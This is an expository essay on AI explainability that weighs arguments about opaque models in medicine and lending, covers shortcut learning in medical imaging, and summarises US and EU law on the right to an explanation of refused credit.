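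The researchers then gave 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short illustrated presentation of the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Before and after, everyone saw 100 pairs of photographs and chose which photograph in each was the man's.

| Group | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
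| People with no experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

The ophthalmologists' years of practice gave them no advantage. Both groups ended up close in accuracy to the researchers' own network, which would have picked correctly in 66% or 73% of pairs, depending on where the photographs came from. A network that other researchers trained on about 1.8 million images would have been correct in 97%. Both groups' accuracy was about a third of the way from guessing to that figure.

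No group received only the presentation or only the practice, so the study cannot show whether participants learned more from the words or the examples. It also cannot show whether the network used the same five differences. Delavari and colleagues confirmed that men's and women's eyes differ in these ways, which makes the differences good reasons for a judgment. To test whether the network's answers depended on them, the researchers could have lightened the area around the disc in men's photographs and checked whether the answers changed.

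A longer list of measurements might recover more of the skill. Delavari and colleagues cite a study that compared about 40 measurements of the retina and combined those that differed, which classified 77.9% of people correctly. They caution that some of these differences may be due to chance, because testing 40 measurements makes false positives likely. Even if all the differences are real, a doctor could not add up dozens of slight ones at a glance, though a computer easily could.

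### Cheng's argument that the valuable part cannot be put into rules

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) tries to prove that a large language model's valuable abilities are precisely the ones rules cannot capture. If someone could fully explain such a model, there would be a set of human-readable rules describing what it does with every input. Cheng argues that these rules would amount to an expert system. Because expert systems have turned out to be much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist.

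"Expert system" has two meanings in this argument. The expert systems that disappointed people in the 1980s contained only rules that specialists could dictate and programmers could maintain. Their failure shows that those rules were not enough, but it is little evidence about rules that no specialist knew, or about sets of rules too long for anyone to write by hand.

A network is a finite program. A computer runs it by following instructions such as "multiply these two numbers, add the result to the total, and if the total is below zero, replace it with zero." Each instruction is easy to read, and a clerk with enough paper and time could follow them all and get the same answer. This set of rules is exactly as capable as the network, but it is too long for anyone to read in full. Reading the weights of a model with 100 billion of them, at one per second, would take more than 3,000 years.

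Cheng could reasonably reply that such a list explains nothing, because someone could read all of it without understanding the model any better. But then "human-readable" has to mean short enough to understand, and the conclusion becomes that no short set of rules describes everything the model does. This is much easier to accept, and even if it is true, people could still understand many of the model's valuable abilities one at a time.

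Cheng considers whether a long enough description could capture a skill, using the story of Cook Ding from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The cook carves oxen with a skill he cannot put into words. Cheng at first grants that a thick enough manual could describe it in theory, but later says that writing it down is impossible in principle, because the best angle for the wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force of the last cut, which all depend on one another and change continuously.

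People can write down relationships between things that continuously affect one another. Each planet's path depends on the pull of all the others, and Newton stated the law governing this in a single line. The cook could not solve equations while cutting, but only because he would be too slow. The sociologist Harry Collins said much the same about riding a bicycle. Cheng rejects his view because decades of work on expert systems failed. But interviewing cooks would probably have failed whether or not their skill could be written down, so we can't tell from that failure whether Collins or Cheng is right.

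Cheng also argues that models cannot supply the missing explanation. Cheng says that a model cannot fully describe itself, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and that a larger model would need explaining in turn. But Gödel's theorem limits what certain formal systems can prove, and many programs print their own complete code. A user can also test the larger model's explanation without understanding how that model works, by changing the case and checking whether the smaller model responds as the explanation predicts.

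The retina study is a counterexample to another of Cheng's claims, that the explainable part of a model is only what expert systems had already achieved. A network led researchers to a rule anyone can understand, that the area around the optic disc is slightly darker in men. No ophthalmologist in the 1980s could have given a programmer that rule for an expert system.

### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

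Rao (2025) proves a more modest result in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treating an explanation as a simpler program that imitates the network. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input.

Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes a network f. If an explanation g gives the same output as f on every input, then any program that computes g also computes f, so K(f) ≤ K(g). An explanation simpler than the network, with K(g) < K(f), must therefore disagree with it on at least one input.

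This is an exact version of Rudin's objection to stand-ins. Any explanation simpler than the network will have at least one exception, like the girl who had stopped wheezing. But this does not establish how common the exceptions are or whether they matter, since the only one might be a photograph of random static that no hospital would ever take.

K also differs from the number of weights. A network with a million weights might have learned the doctor's rule of requiring at least twelve of her twenty cues, and that rule would be a short explanation of its decisions, with no exceptions. No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so failing to find a short explanation does not show that none exists.

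Rao's stronger claim, about systems whose yes-or-no answers follow no pattern, is false. Rao says that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. With twenty cues, the table has about a million entries. Someone could copy out the first 90% and answer "no" to everything else. The result would be a tenth shorter than the table but wrong on only about 5% of inputs. Rao's figure of a quarter holds only for explanations less than about a fifth as long as the table. In any case, a network that does well on new cases must have found some pattern in them, so its answers are not random.

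An explanation can also get longer as the number of features grows. One way to describe a network whose output changes smoothly is to divide each feature's range into ten parts and record one answer for each combination. This takes 100 entries for two features and 10²⁰ for twenty. Rao uses a similar grid to show how quickly the length can grow. But some networks with twenty features can be described by a one-line formula that adds the features up.

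Rao also argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate over a limited range of inputs. This is closer to what a doctor usually wants. When the network flags the quiet girl with asthma, the doctor needs a rule that holds for children like her, and "urgent if the skin between the ribs pulls in" may be enough even if the network treats adults differently. Someone still has to decide which children are like her, just as the hospital had to decide which of a doctor's past cases to count.

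## What people are owed when a machine decides

A hospital may find that its network spots exhaustion in children with asthma more often than its doctors do, but never find a short rule that matches the network, even for those children. It then has to decide whether to rely on the network without such a rule. Parents whose child is sent home based on the network's judgment may want to know why, and they had no say in whether the hospital used it.

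### Accuracy before explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that accuracy should count for more than explanation in medicine. He pointed out that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and are still unsure why it helps.

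Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying more often than the people who took neither.

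London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors lack that knowledge, so he thinks they should trust a careful test over a plausible theory. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice".

London wants regulators to approve a system for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular conditions, so that hospitals do not trust it with everything. Before approval, its makers would have to test it on data from several places and then compare it with current care in a trial.

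In 2021 the philosopher Juan Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma defended a similar view, applying reliabilism to computer programs. They think a doctor can justifiably believe an unexplained result if there is good evidence that the program is reliable, such as tests of the software, checks that small changes don't disrupt it, and a history of successful use. But they don't think this settles what the doctor should do. A program might reliably predict that an operation would give a man three more months of life, but he may still refuse the operation if he would spend most of that time in hospital.

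### The double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people often demand more of machines than of one another. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said that nobody should deploy a system that substantially affects people's lives unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. A loan officer might fail that test, because he may decide in the first few seconds that he likes a well-dressed applicant, approve her loan on that basis, and then give her income as his reason.

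Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three kinds of explanation. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night. A physicist could in principle explain this by describing the matter in her brain, and a neuroscientist by describing how the parts of her brain work together. Her friends would say that she is saving for a house and spent too much last week. People accept this third kind of explanation from one another and from judges and officials, and they don't require a judge to explain a sentence by describing his brain.

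Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, but think it should be the kind of explanation people give each other. An insurer could tell a driver how much her age, experience and night driving raised her estimated risk of an accident, and she would learn little more from the program's code.

They also expect bias to be easier to correct in a machine than in a person. A passport system might reject photographs of Asian applicants because it misclassifies their eyes as closed. Its developers can train it on more Asian faces, whereas evidence often fails to change a prejudiced official's mind. Adding data works less well when the data reflect past discrimination. If the police arrested Black people more readily than white people, more arrest records would reproduce the same bias.

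Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: opaque systems are at least as transparent as people, and if they are, it is a mistake to complain that they should be more transparent. Hill replies that people are worried because machines are opaque in a different way. This seems right, because a hospital knows roughly how doctors go wrong, so it limits their hours and gets second opinions on difficult cases. A network might miss an obvious fracture because of something in the border of the image, and nobody would know to guard against that.

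The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022. Their main example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the angle of the aircraft relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. To know what to change, an engineer needs to know that the design depended on one sensor. It would not be enough to say that the software "believed" the nose was too high, which is the kind of explanation Mary's friends give.

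Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and change a program much more easily than a brain, which makes them more responsible for what the program does. If decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made, machines should usually meet the higher standard.

The crash shows what investigators need, but a wiring diagram might not help a passenger's family. Engineers had also written the rules that the Boeing software followed, so investigators could read them. A hospital can rerun a case with one detail removed, which is a better example of how much easier machines are to examine. This test takes little effort, so a hospital has little excuse for never running it.

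Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is that some networks have nothing like a reason to report. A network that recognises dogs might depend on the seventh power of one pixel's brightness divided by the cube of another's, which matches no concept that people have. This is a serious problem for photographs but matters less for loan applications, because the lender can change the applicant's income on the form and see whether the decision changes.

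How much explanation a machine needs may also depend on what people let it do, since a doctor who gets an unexplained warning can still examine the patient. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against letting unexplained systems act on their own in medicine, but not against all unexplained systems.

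### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published the kind of result that London's argument depends on. Their system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in steps. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient, which examinations matter and which tests to order. The system revises its diagnosis as the answers come in.

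EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results of a study in which researchers gave simulated cases to the system and to physicians.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

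If the difference on the emergency cases were the same size in a real hospital, the system would correctly diagnose 330 more patients in every thousand than a physician working alone. It would be hard to tell those patients that the hospital had ignored the system because nobody could fully explain it.

The study does not show that the difference would persist in medical practice. The physicians worked alone, while a hospital would usually send its most puzzling patients to specialists. Nobody measured whether any patient got better. The complex cases also came from a medical journal, which tends to choose cases for their remarkable diagnoses. A system can do very well on such cases and still suggest rare diseases for people with common ones. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to it and researchers will compare its assessments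 with those of physicians.

MAI-DxO is also less of a black box than a network that outputs only a diagnosis, because it leaves a list of its questions and the tests it ordered. Even if its written reasoning isn't faithful, a doctor can see from this list that, for example, none of the questions covered the patient's recent travel.

### Right answers from the wrong cue

A good score on real cases can still mislead a hospital. John Zech and colleagues showed this in 2018 by training networks to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34% showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. Judging by source alone, an X-ray from Mount Sinai was therefore nearly 30 times as likely to show pneumonia.

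The researchers scored each method on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | X-rays tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on both hospitals | New X-rays from the same two hospitals | 0.93 |
| Rule that looks only at which hospital an X-ray came from | New X-rays from the same two hospitals | 0.86 |
| Network trained on both hospitals | X-rays from a third group of hospitals, in Indiana | 0.82 |

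Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Heat maps suggested that it relied partly on the metal markers that technicians put in the picture to show left and right. As with the network that recognised horses by a watermark, testing on new images from the same sources would not have revealed the problem. The Indiana X-rays revealed that something was wrong, and the heat maps helped to show what.

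Testing in more hospitals might not have helped in another case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The most accurate was a neural network, but it rated patients with asthma as safer than others. They did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the network to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that was saving them. The researchers noticed the danger because they had trained another model on the same patients that consisted of readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk.

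London thinks this example proves less than people suppose. The network was right about patients who receive standard care, and it could help a hospital find groups who need more care than they now get. The mistake would have been to use it for a question nobody had tested it on. This is a fair reply, and limiting each system to tested uses would have prevented the harm. But someone has to notice that two uses are different, and in this case people noticed because of the readable rule.

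More recent systems have the same weakness. In 2025 Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen examined ten models that hospitals and researchers can use to analyse images of tissue, for example to identify cancers. All ten strongly registered which medical centre an image came from. The biology of the tissue outweighed the centre in only one model, and only slightly. When the models misclassified an image, they tended to confuse it with images of other tissue from the same centre. The researchers found this by comparing images from different centres.

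In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft tested large general-purpose models on medical questions that came with images. When the researchers removed the images, the models often still chose the right answer. This is not always a fault, since the symptoms in the question may point to the answer. But small changes to the wording could also make the models switch answers, and they wrote convincing but flawed reasoning. These explanations would have reassured a doctor who relied on them, and only a wider test exposed the problem.

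So explanations sometimes reveal that a model relies on an accidental cue, but they can also hide it. The asthma rule was visible because the model was readable, but in the other examples, tests on altered or unfamiliar cases were more useful for finding such cues. These tests work only if the new cases lack the accidental cue. If every hospital in the country used the same markers in the same way, a network could pass a national test and fail abroad.

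This weakens London's comparison with drugs. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, so a trial in one city is fairly good evidence about patients in another. A network's accuracy can depend on the scanner, the markers and the mix of patients. A hospital that wants to rely on a network's record therefore needs evidence from its own wards, and needs to check again whenever it replaces its equipment. London asks for tests in varied settings and regular checks afterwards, and accidental cues are a reason to take those requirements more seriously than his main claim about accuracy.

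### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, someone can be sure of a result without trusting whoever found it or knowing how they found it. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its core, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The proof may have come from a mathematician's dream or from a neural network trained on unknown data. An accidental cue could lead the network to try an invalid step, but the kernel would reject it.

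People still have to trust that the kernel has no serious errors and that the formal statement means what its author intended. The first is plausible because programmers keep the kernel small and many people examine it. The second can fail easily. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the author has declared them to be natural numbers, and someone who forgets this may prove a different theorem from the one they intended. No program can rule this out entirely, so a person has to read the statement and recognise what it means.

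A proof can be certain without helping people understand the result. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in a proof assistant in 2005, which removed any reasonable doubt. But few people who know the theorem is true feel they know why four colours are enough.

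In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A checked proof fully justifies believing a theorem, so the medallists were not asking for better evidence. Mathematicians also want ideas they can use on the next problem.

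### A refused loan

A loan decision can't be checked the way a formal proof can, because there is no formal statement of who ought to get a loan. The bank's records also have a large gap, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the bank lends to 600 of them, of whom 95% repay. It has judged 570 of the 600 correctly. If 100 of the 400 people it refused would have repaid, it judged the other 300 correctly, and its accuracy across all 1,000 is 87%. If 300 would have repaid, its accuracy is 67%. The bank would see the same 95% repayment rate either way, so a refused applicant cannot rely on the bank's record to show that it treats people like her correctly.

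The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to an explanation in such cases. She based this right on their interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to look after their own interests when dealing with institutions they cannot easily avoid. An applicant who knows what the bank counts can plan, for example by paying on time if missed payments count against her. She can also contest a mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name.

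Accuracy does not meet either need. An applicant who knows only that the bank's system is right 87% of the time does not know what to do next, or whether her case is among the 13% it gets wrong. Brennan made a similar point about booksellers, who had to decide what to stock before any judge had looked at it.

Explanations can also help people to cheat. If a system favours applicants who use an expensive phone, people who learn this can borrow one, and the phone will no longer help predict who repays. But paying bills on time is harder to fake, and people who start doing so may really become better risks. The risk of cheating is therefore partly a reason not to use cues like the phone. Vredenburgh thinks the drawbacks of explaining are tolerable. That is easier to accept for loans, where simple models often do about as well as complicated ones, than for reading X-rays.

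### What the law requires in December 2026

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender to give the applicant its main specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on the rule also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

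The reasons can be very brief. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. The commentary also allows lenders to choose which reasons to give in different ways, such as comparing the applicant with people who only just qualified or with all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
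| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 35 | 30 |
| Debt compared with income | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 65 | 110 | 140 |

She falls furthest behind on the length of her credit history when compared with people who just qualified, but on payment history when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are true, but they would lead her to make different plans, and she can't learn from either what would be enough to qualify. Even if she waited until the length of her credit history earned 35 points, her total would be only 90.

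The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore cannot avoid the rule just by having a person sign the refusal.

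In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court explained what information counts as meaningful. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found that the customer could not be relied on to pay. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear and concise account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result. In the example above, the lender could tell the applicant that she needed 45 more points to qualify and which changes would earn them.

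A company may say that such an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The court held that the company must then give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides the matter by weighing the secret against the customer's right.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as those that assess credit, screen job applicants or sort emergency patients by urgency. Someone seriously and adversely affected by a decision can ask the organisation to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision.

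Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the Act's duties for the listed systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, so technically it may already apply. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk also appear to be postponed, so an organisation can argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027. People who want an explanation before then will probably do better to rely on the GDPR.

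| Law | When it applies | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (United States) | A lender refuses credit, whether a person or a machine decided | The main factors actually used, even in a few words |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | An organisation makes a significant decision by automated means alone | A plain account of how it actually used the person's data, perhaps showing what would have changed the result |
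| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a serious adverse decision on a listed high-risk system, probably from December 2027 | The system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements |

None of these laws requires a lender to explain every weight in its network, so they are close to what Zerilli and colleagues recommend. But the American rule and the European ruling both require that people be told the reasons actually used. That is more than people can expect from a judge, whose published opinion may leave out what really persuaded him.

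It is also more than a stand-in model can guarantee. A lender that copied a stand-in's reasons into its letters could give the wrong ones even where the stand-in and the network agreed, as happened with the hospital's rule about wheezing. The lender can test a letter before sending it by changing the stated factor on the application and running the network again. If the applicant's score stays the same, the letter probably gives the wrong reason.
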